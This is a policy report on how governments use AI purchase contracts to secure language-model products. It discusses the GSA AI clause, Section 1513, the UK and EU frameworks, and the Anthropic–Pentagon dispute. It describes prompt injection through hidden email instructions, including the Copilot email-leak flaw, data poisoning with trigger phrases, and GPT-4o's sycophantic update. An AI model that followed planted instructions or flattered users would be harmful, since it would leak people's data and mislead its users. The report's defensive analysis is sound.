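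The calculation treats each agency separately, but a bad update from a popular vendor hits thousands of customers at once. Installing in stages reduces that danger and fits within three days. The parks agency can patch one of its 20 servers, watch it for a few hours, patch five more overnight and finish the next day. A fault like CrowdStrike's would show up on the first machine within minutes. Class D's shortest limit, 12 hours, leaves little time for this, so a careful provider would block the attack or switch off the affected feature within the 12 hours, then release the patch once it passed its tests.

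## What security terms do governments put in AI contracts?

A patching deadline helps only with flaws that a patch can fix. Suppose the parks agency adds an AI assistant to its booking site. The assistant reads visitors' emails, looks up their bookings and changes their dates. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to answer written requests. The software around the model needs patches like any other, but the model itself creates risks that ordinary software does not, and governments have only recently begun to write contract terms to address these risks.

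### What else needs protecting

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the file that stores them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal them. The vendor has the strongest reason to guard its own model, but the agency also has a stake if the vendor has fine-tuned a copy (trained it further) on the agency's records, because that copy may reproduce visitors' names and addresses.

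Attackers can also tamper with the text a model learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues planted documents in the training data of models of several sizes. About 250 were enough to make each model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A dangerous hidden behaviour may be harder to plant than gibberish, but a buyer who did not know the phrase would be unlikely to find either by testing.

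The agency's requests to the model also need protection. Staff may paste in personal records or unpublished plans, and even harmless requests can reveal the agency's plans when seen together. If staff ask hundreds of questions about closing one campsite, anyone who can see the requests can guess that it is about to close.

The assistant also reads text written by strangers. A visitor could send an email with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to reply with the last fifty bookings. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A single email could make Copilot leak internal information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw and reported no affected customers.

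Finally, a model's behaviour can change when the vendor updates it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company's routine tests had produced good results. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, then began restoring the previous version three days after the release. If an agency's assistant ran on that model, its behaviour would have changed for a few days without the agency buying or installing anything.

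### No line of code to correct

Programmers have known for decades how to prevent SQL injection, in which a database runs commands that an attacker types into a form. LLMs have no equivalent safeguard against prompt injection, in which a model follows commands placed in text it reads, such as an email. This is because the model receives the agency's instructions and the email as one stream of text. A vendor can train it to ignore commands in emails, but training only makes it less likely to follow them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. It advised designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage.

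Other bad behaviour is also hard to remove because it comes from billions of weights acting together, so an engineer has no single faulty line to rewrite. The vendor can train the model further, but this may change other behaviour too. It can also add instructions, filter inputs and outputs, or return to an older version, as OpenAI did. The most dependable measure is often to restrict what the assistant can access. If it can open only the booking of the person who wrote the email, a hidden instruction cannot make it disclose fifty others.

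Confirming that a repair worked is also harder. Suppose the repaired assistant still reveals another visitor's address once in every 10,000 emails. A test with 1,000 emails has about a 90 percent chance of missing the flaw, yet an agency that receives 200,000 emails a year would leak about 20 addresses. An attacker will succeed more often, because he can keep rewording his email until one version works.

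FedRAMP's new rules probably cover prompt injection, since they apply to any weakness in a cloud service. A provider could block known attacks within the rules' time limits but could not show that it had removed the weakness, which might remain an "accepted vulnerability" for as long as the service exists.

### GSA's clause for language models

The most detailed American terms are in a clause that GSA finished in late September 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation from its own acquisition regulation, so it took effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers use a deviation's new text at once, requires them to use it from the effective date, and lets them decide whether to add it to contracts already signed. For the AI clause, the effective date was 19 October. GSA also planned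 to add the clause to its catalogue of contracts in early November, which would bring it to every agency that orders AI products there.

Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent, an AI-enabled office tool or a similar product, if an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the product. The clause would cover the booking assistant, but not the booking company's own use of a chatbot to draft sales letters, as long as the agency neither receives nor uses that chatbot.

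Where the clause applies, it overrides the vendor's terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking a button. This is a large change for office software with added AI features, where the vendor's default terms had usually applied.

### What the vendor may do with the agency's data

GSA's second draft, published in June, gave the government ownership of what its staff put into a model and what the model generated for them. The final version excludes the vendor's own material and technical information about the system from that ownership. Companies that host, support or secure the service may see government data only as far as the contract requires.

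The final clause also introduces "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, alone or together, how the government works. The hundreds of questions about one campsite would fit this definition even if no single question revealed anything. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, had proposed a similar test at a public session in July. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes her as saying that it helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and damaging the product.

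When the contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data and anything it built from that data for the government, and must document the deletion in writing. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a consultant's advice to private buyers, the duty covers fine-tuned weights, embeddings (numerical summaries of documents that help a model search them), indexes and caches. The first draft, in March, required the vendor to certify deletion. GSA may have softened this because its regulation generally forbids it to demand certifications.

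A vendor can easily delete a fine-tuned copy of a model. But if it had used the agency's emails to train the main model that all its customers use, it could not remove the emails from the weights, and the only sure remedy would be to retrain the model without them. A rule against such training therefore protects the agency far better than a duty to delete. The March 2026 draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* prohibited such training for any model, and White House policy requires agencies to prohibit it unless they have explicitly consented.

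The vendor must also provide a record of what the system did. For an AI agent that works in several steps, the record must summarize its intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved, which model handled the request, and which people at the vendor saw the data. If the assistant sent fifty bookings to a stranger, the record should help staff find the email that caused it. This requirement covers only functions that the system performs and records. A vendor that lacks a required capability when it wins the contract may promise its best efforts to build it. GSA acknowledges that the summary is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

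### Seven days after the vendor notices

A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, makes its answers less truthful, degrades its performance or increases bias. The contractor must describe the change and its purpose, how it evaluated the effects, and what harm it found.

The seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem. Suppose the booking company updates its assistant on 1 March and discovers on 20 March that the new version obeys hidden instructions more often. It has until 27 March to inform the agency, which by then has used the weaker version for 26 days. A vendor that never tests for the problem never identifies it and owes no notice. The duty also applies only when the service changes, so this term does not require the vendor to tell the agency if a researcher publishes a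 new trick that works on an unchanged assistant.

When a contractor replaces a model, it must also make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version or 15 days if it is a minor one. During that time, the agency can test both models on the same emails. Zava warns buyers to prepare their own tests beforehand, because otherwise the period will run out without a useful evaluation.

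Many contractors build products on another company's model and don't control when it is replaced. They must pass on the model maker's notice within five business days and do their best to arrange access to the successor. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 models on 30 November. A contractor that waited the full five business days would have told its agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days, enough for the 30-day comparison if the successor was available soon. If Anthropic had given only 30 days' notice, the agency could not have had the full 30 days.

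### Government tests and the right to stop

The government may run its own automated tests on the version of the system its staff use. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses, and the contractor must use its best efforts to provide the necessary tools. Testing this version matters because its filters, instructions and access to data can make it behave differently from the model alone.

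The right to test may be the most useful part of the clause for security. The parks agency could send the assistant a few hundred emails with hidden instructions every month and check whether more of the attacks succeed after an update. That would reveal changes the vendor had missed or kept quiet about. But someone in the government has to write the tests and keep them up to date, and the clause doesn't require agencies to run any. Under the March draft, the government could keep its tests secret. This would stop vendors from training their models to pass the tests, but it would also make it harder for them to fix the problems the tests find.

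An agency that dislikes the results can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problems, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). If the government ends the contract for cause, the vendor may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order for the booking assistant, the vendor would pay at most $100,000.

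The right to suspend partly makes up for the lack of a patch, because an agency that finds a dangerous behaviour can switch the assistant off while the vendor looks for a remedy. The right would be much harder to use if the agency had cut the staff who used to answer emails.

### Subcontractors and open models

The contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. The final text counts a company as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. The contractor must make its best efforts to vet these subcontractors, keep evidence that it did so, and tell the contracting officer of any material violation within 72 hours.

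GSA treats models differently depending on how much their makers publish. Contractors need not pass on the terms about foreign origin, ownership and control for open-source components or for fully open models, which come with their weights, code, and training and test data. This exception does not cover open-weight models, which come with weights that anyone can download but not the training code and data.

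One security argument for the distinction is that outsiders can search published training data for planted documents, whereas someone who has only the weights can test the model but cannot see what it learned from. However, an agency can run an open-weight model on its own servers, so its data never reaches the developer. The exception may also matter little, because a developer that only publishes a file and never touches government data does not appear to meet the definition of a subcontractor. The contractor that builds a product on the file would still have to meet the clause's requirements.

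### Little of it is about attackers

| Duty in the GSA clause | Main purpose | What it does against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on using and seeing government data | Data control | Leaves fewer people and places to steal it from |
| Deletion at the end of the contract | Data control | Leaves nothing to steal later |
| Record of the system's actions | Security and oversight | Helps staff trace an attack afterwards |
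| Terms on foreign origin and control | Security | Reduces the risk of deliberate tampering |
| Vetting and binding subcontractors | Data control | Extends the other duties to more companies |
| Seven-day notice of harmful changes | Security and neutrality | Warns the agency of weakened guardrails |
| Access to the successor model | Continuity | Gives the agency time to test for weaknesses |
| Government testing | Whatever the agency tests for | Can expose hidden-instruction attacks |
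| Right to suspend | Any of these | Stops an attack that has no quick remedy |
| Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | Neutrality | Nothing |

Only the record of actions and the foreign-control terms are mainly for security. The notice, testing and suspension terms could also improve security a great deal, but only if agencies use them for that purpose. None of the duties in the table requires a vendor to test for prompt injection before delivery, protect the weights of its main model, or fix a dangerous behaviour within a set time. The March draft didn't require these either, but it did require vendors to report security incidents to CISA within 72 hours, send daily updates and keep the relevant logs for 90 days.

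GSA called the clause "basic safeguarding" of data, so the omission may have been deliberate. Vendors that host AI as a cloud service also need FedRAMP certification, which covers the security of their servers. But neither scheme clearly sets out what the booking company should do about an assistant that follows instructions from strangers.

### Three drafts in seven months

The March draft drew heavy criticism for its broad scope, its ban on foreign components (including open-source data and research), and the unlimited licence it gave the government (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA held two rounds of comments and rewrote most of the disputed terms.

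| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, but not those in common commercial products | Products with an LLM as a material feature, including office tools |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening based on risk | Terms remain, with exceptions for open models |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles", with no "ideological dogmas" | Ban on partisan or ideological judgments | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
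| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for every company that provides the AI system | Duties depend on a company's role | Duties follow government data |
| Cost of removing a system | No limit | Limited | At most 25 percent of the order |

The June draft also dropped a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It no longer included a term forbidding AI systems to refuse requests because of the vendor's own policies, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). That term would have weakened security in some cases, because refusals help protect a model from misuse.

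The best practical objection came from companies that use models made by others. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explained that most contractors integrate or use models and cannot make a model neutral, stop the model's maker from having staff read some requests, or force it to reveal intermediate steps. The June draft would also have required contractors to state, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. Model makers typically do not tell customers this, so a contractor could have been in breach over facts it had no means of learning.

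GSA partly accommodated the coalition, which had asked for an outright exemption where a model maker refuses to cooperate. Contractors must now use "best efforts" in choosing subcontractors, and the five-day rule accounts for the fact that they may not control when a model retires. The exemption would have been easy to abuse, because a contractor could have reduced its obligations to the agency by choosing the least cooperative supplier.

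The coalition also worried about ownership. If the booking company's campsite guide shaped the assistant's answers, the June text could have made the government the owner of passages from the guide. The final definitions exclude the vendor's underlying material, including anything it develops independently after the contract begins. The government gave up little by agreeing to this, because owning a vendor's guidebook would not improve security.

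Makers of open models wanted duties to depend on who holds the data. Will quotes Nvidia's comment that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", a principle GSA largely adopted. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, sought an exemption for open-weight developers that host no service. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the duties on such developers unworkable and asked GSA to phase the clause in. GSA made the final text mandatory for new contracts three weeks after releasing it. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

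Neutrality remains the most disputed subject. Vendors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods connected with the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA deleted the list of principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room for political abuse. The vague wording also has a security drawback, because agencies have limited time to test a model and tests for ideology leave less time for tests for hidden instructions.

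### The White House memoranda behind the clause

GSA wrote the clause to carry out OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which covers solicitations issued from about October 2025, except those for national security systems. Under the memorandum, AI contracts must bar vendors from using non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent, and must let agencies take their data elsewhere. They should let agencies monitor the system's performance and risks, and require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The memorandum also favours American AI products. Most of this concerns data, competition and cost.

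M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out President Trump's July 2025 order against what he called "woke AI", which lets agencies buy only LLMs that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Agencies must obtain basic documents from vendors, such as the acceptable use policy and a description of the model and its limits, and must give users a way to report bad answers. The documents could also help security staff, because a description of how a developer tested its model may show whether it checked for prompt injection. The order told agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, which also helps security because each extra copy of the weights could be stolen.

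GSA's clause covers data and neutrality more fully than attacks, largely because GSA had to follow the two OMB memoranda, which gave detailed instructions on data and neutrality and far fewer on attacks. The main financial penalty in the March draft would have required a vendor to pay for removing its system if it broke the unbiased AI principles. The draft named no such penalty for a security failure.

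### Section 1513

The defence department has the clearest legal instruction on AI security. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems for the department. It must address insider threats, supply chain tampering, data poisoning, and theft or accidental exposure of the technology. It must protect the model's weights, its training data and the methods used to build it, among other things.

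Congress wanted the strictest rules for the most capable systems, which hostile governments have the most reason to steal. That is sensible, because a company supplying a small model for sorting invoices would gain little from defences against a foreign intelligence service and might not be able to afford them.

Section 1513 can bind vendors only after the department writes the framework and adds it to its acquisition rules. The civilian rule on secure software stalled at that second step. Congress asked for a progress report by 16 June 2026. It also told the department to build on existing schemes such as CMMC, but the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments four weeks after the report was due. If the AI framework relies on CMMC for checking, AI companies may be left to assess the security of their own model weights.

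Two other federal efforts overlap with this one. President Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, in June 2026, and the White House science office has been working on standards for buying AI. A vendor that sells the same model to civilian and defence agencies would benefit if all of these efforts required the same evidence.

### Britain writes the security part first

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, lists data poisoning and hidden instructions among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should identify and protect their models, data and prompts, test for security before release, monitor the system's behaviour, and dispose of data and models safely.

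Under the British code, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. They should also help the organisations that run the system to evaluate changes, for example by giving them early access. GSA's clause similarly gives the agency time to test the successor, but the British code goes further because the developer should already have tested it.

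The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. A standard is easier for buyers to use than a government code, because a buyer in any country can cite its number in a contract and an assessor can check a product against it. The code and the standard are both voluntary, so a British department that wants the principles to bind a supplier has to write them into the contract. Cyber Essentials, the certificate the department may already require, does not test AI models.

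Like NIST's framework for secure software, the code lets each developer choose its own methods. A buyer would have to ask how a developer tested for hidden instructions and how often those instructions succeeded.

### Europe's template and California's form

The European Union has model contract clauses that help public buyers apply its law on AI, the AI Act. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current clauses in March 2025, building on terms that the city of Amsterdam had developed. The full version is for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, and a lighter version is for others. The booking assistant would probably need only the lighter version.

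The high-risk clauses cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They follow the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to alter their behaviour, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. A buyer can demand a correction under the contract without waiting for the regulator to act. Buyers can choose whether to use the clauses, but those that do must fill in the annexes that set the required level of security. A small town without an AI specialist may copy the template and leave that part vague.

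California's rules focus on identifying AI in what the state buys. Under 2024 state guidelines, bidders must disclose any generative AI in their offer and describe it on a standard form. The buying department's technology chief then assesses the risk, and the department must consult the state's technology department if the risk is moderate or high. The state can add special terms to the contract or reject the bid. The rules catch AI that buyers do not realise a product contains, which the other schemes can miss. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to develop further requirements for AI vendors, mainly about illegal content, bias and civil rights.

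| Terms | Binding on vendors? | Strongest point on security | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Yes, in the contracts it covers | The government can test the live system and switch it off | No required defences against hidden instructions |
| Section 1513 | Not until the defence department writes rules | Protection of weights from theft | Depends on rules still to come |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Only if a contract cites them | Security testing before release and after major updates | No measure of how much testing is enough |
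| EU model clauses | Only if a buyer uses them | A contractual claim to the AI Act's protections | The buyer sets the required level |
| California's rules | Yes, for disclosure | Reveals AI that the buyer might not notice | Few fixed security requirements |

A buyer could combine these terms. The parks agency could start with the GSA clause, require the developer to meet EN 304 223, and add two conditions. The first would limit how often hidden instructions can succeed in the agency's monthly test, for example to 2 in 1,000 emails. The second would let the assistant open only the booking of the person who wrote to it. The agency can check the second condition much more reliably than the first, because it is enforced by ordinary code, which can be patched.

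## How much bargaining power does a government have over AI companies?

The parks agency can ask for a limit on how often hidden instructions succeed, but whether the AI company agrees depends on what each side would lose if the deal fell through. The government pays the leading AI companies little compared with what their other customers pay, so most of its bargaining power has to come from something other than its spending.

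### About 3 percent of revenue

When Anthropic sued the defence department in March 2026, its executives gave the court unusually detailed figures, which The Standard summarises in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic's total revenue was then running at just over $19 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026).

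| Anthropic's estimate | Amount | Share of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from existing and expected defence department contracts | More than $150 million | About 0.8% |
| Yearly revenue expected from the whole public sector in 2026 | More than $500 million | About 2.6% |
| 2026 revenue the government's actions could cost, including private customers | "Multiple billions" | 10% or more |

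The executives wanted to convince a judge that losing this business would hurt, so they had no reason to understate its size. The public-sector share may have fallen since. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Public-sector revenue would need to have reached about $1.8 billion a year to keep its 2.6 percent share. OpenAI, Google and xAI do not seem to have published comparable figures.

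In the earlier vendor model, G is therefore modest for the government as a whole and tiny for a parks agency. The figure in the table's third row is much larger because it includes companies that might drop Anthropic to stay on good terms with the government. Even $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" can mean, is four times what Anthropic expected to earn from the public sector.

### A year of AI for a dollar

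In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Within a week, Anthropic made a similar offer that included Congress and the courts. Google then offered its product for 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for up to a year to agencies that already had its most expensive office licence.

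These prices saved agencies money and let staff try several products. The companies gained users, a government reference and a good position for later paid contracts. But an agency that pays $1 has very little to withhold from a vendor that breaks a promise. Under GSA's later AI clause, for example, a vendor would have to pay at most 25 cents for the removal of its system on a $1 order. A vendor that loses money on every government user also has little reason to do extra work for one of them.

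The company wants the agency to renew at the full price, which might give the agency some leverage, but by then leaving has become expensive. Suppose the parks agency has used an assistant for a year at $1, and the vendor now asks for $400,000 a year. A rival offers an equally good one for $350,000, but moving would cost $100,000 because the agency would have to retrain staff, reconnect the booking database and repeat its tests for hidden instructions. For a one-year contract, staying costs $400,000 and leaving costs $450,000. The vendor could therefore refuse a security term worth $40,000 to the agency and still keep the contract.

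The rival's lower price would save $150,000 over three years, so the agency should switch. An agency that plans further ahead is therefore harder to lock in. It can also ask for its security terms when it signs the $1 deal, while the vendor is still competing for users. The White House requirement that AI contracts let agencies take their data elsewhere also helps, because it lowers the cost of leaving.

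Microsoft had used free offers before. ProPublica reported in 2024 that, after the SolarWinds attack, the company gave agencies free upgrades to its most expensive security licences and sent consultants to install them. Former Microsoft employees said the company expected agencies to keep paying when the free period ended, because replacing the products would be costly and disruptive. Microsoft said it was responding to the administration's urgent request for better security. Both accounts can be true, because an agency that accepted the upgrade got better security and a weaker bargaining position. The upgraded licences included the logs in which the State Department later spotted the 2023 intrusion.

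### Clearances, contractors and suppliers

Government approval can help an AI company sell to private customers, and losing it can make those customers wary. After the defence department labelled Anthropic a security risk, a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract. Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million ran into trouble, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, according to The Standard. The government had not required any of them to stop using Claude.

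The government can also put pressure on an AI company's customers and suppliers if they work for the government. Anthropic's finance chief expected the company to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the defence department. Losing suppliers can matter even more. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

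The government has more power over AI companies as a regulator than as a customer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic then switched the models off for all its customers to be sure of complying. No agency could have achieved this by threatening to cancel an order. Commerce later lifted the restrictions.

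A government has less bargaining power when it has few suppliers to choose from. Claude had been the only AI model approved for the military's classified networks, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume*. The defence department gave itself six months to remove Claude. A buyer that has already paid to connect several models can replace one of them in days, so its threat to leave is more believable.

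Middlemen weaken the government's position with AI as they do with other software. The defence department used Claude mainly through contractors and partners' platforms, and those partners, rather than the department, agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Removing a model is also harder when contractors have built it into their own products. Trade associations told a court that their members did not know which rules applied to work that Claude had helped produce.

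### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for national security customers allowed uses such as offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Most public information about the dispute over these two prohibitions comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

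In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to give up the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" wording in all the department's contracts for AI services.

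Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that keeps a supplier's products out of government work. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

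The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that depended on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, when Anthropic received the letter, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks, told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close here".

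OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract reflected its own limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and that it would keep its technical safeguards. The main difference appears to be that OpenAI's limits relied largely on existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the law allowed the use. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Some consumers also disliked the deal. ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent in a day, and Claude downloads rose 51 percent that weekend, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Quartz.

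### What each side argued

The department argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms would give it an "operational veto". He said the company's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic replied that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection to that use.

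The department also worried about sabotage. AI models are hard to inspect, so a vendor that disapproved of the department's work might hide a harmful change in a future version. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thought a vendor creates uncertainty for the military if it supplies an essential system and keeps control over its lawful uses.

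Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It had offered to help the department move to another vendor, so the department could have bought something else. Anthropic saw the designation as punishment for airing the disagreement in public.

### Two laws and two courts

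Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Measures challenged | The president's order, Hegseth's announcement and a designation under a 2010 defence law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
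| First decision | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on evidence about how Claude works. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it runs on the department's systems, and the department tests each new model before using it. The department did not dispute this, and it stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The remaining risk was a hidden change in a later version, and the department accepted that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other opaque AI models. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had applied a law meant for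 covert sabotage too broadly. She also found no sign that Hegseth had considered milder measures, which the law requires him to do.

The appeals court in Washington deferred more to the department. At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In their majority opinion, they found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson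 dissented.

The two courts disagreed mostly about how far judges should trust the secretary's prediction about a supplier. The experiments with planted training documents suggest that the concern about hidden changes is technically reasonable, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude. The department argues that a vendor that objects to its missions has more reason to make such changes. Lin wanted some evidence that Anthropic would do so, but the majority in Washington did not think the law required that much.

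On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November. Until the court decides, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin ruled against the president's order to other agencies and the ban on all business with military contractors.

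### Punishing a vendor is easier than setting a standard

Agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed it from its systems by the end of the following week. Biden ordered a rule on secure software development in 2021, but almost five years later there was still no draft. Telling agencies to stop using a product takes one instruction, but a security standard needs agreed wording, a way to check compliance and vendors willing to do the work.

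The department used this power to demand that Anthropic remove two safeguards, both prohibitions on how the department could use Claude. GSA's first draft of its AI clause, published the same month as the formal designation, would likewise have stopped AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. People who want governments to demand safer AI through their purchases should expect some officials to use the same leverage to demand fewer limits.

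Anthropic could afford to refuse the department's terms because public-sector business was a small share of its revenue. The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February, according to Quartz. Lin suspended most of the punishment after a month, so that growth does not show that the punishment was mild. A company that earned most of its money from defence contracts would probably have had to accept the terms. The trade associations that supported Anthropic in court said their members feared similar treatment without warning.

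The dispute is weak evidence about ordinary security terms, because neither side was arguing about patches, break-in reports or tests for hidden instructions. Anthropic had already accepted demanding security conditions. It went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, obtained FedRAMP's highest level of approval in June 2025 and let the department test each model before using it. Anthropic had to meet these conditions to sell to the department, and it did so without public complaint. But the conditions mostly protected the government's own copies of Claude, so Anthropic's acceptance doesn't show that a government could make an AI company change the product it sells to everyone.

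A supply-chain designation is also too drastic a penalty for ordinary breaches. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model offered for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. If the government finds it hard to do without a supplier it has called a security risk, it is unlikely to ban one for delivering a patch four days late. The parks agency would need a smaller penalty for that, such as withholding a month's payment, but under a $1 contract that is about eight cents.

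## What can a purchase contract not regulate about AI?

An AI company that dislikes the terms of a purchase contract can decline to sell, as Anthropic did when it refused the defence department's wording. A law binds every company that sells where it applies. In the United States, contracts now settle many questions about AI that legislatures have left open, and critics doubt that contracts are suited to this.

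### "Regulation by contract"

Jessica Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (March 2026) argues against relying on "regulation by contract," a system in which rules on military AI come from deals with individual vendors instead of from statutes. Such deals bind only the parties that signed them, and the public has no say in their wording.

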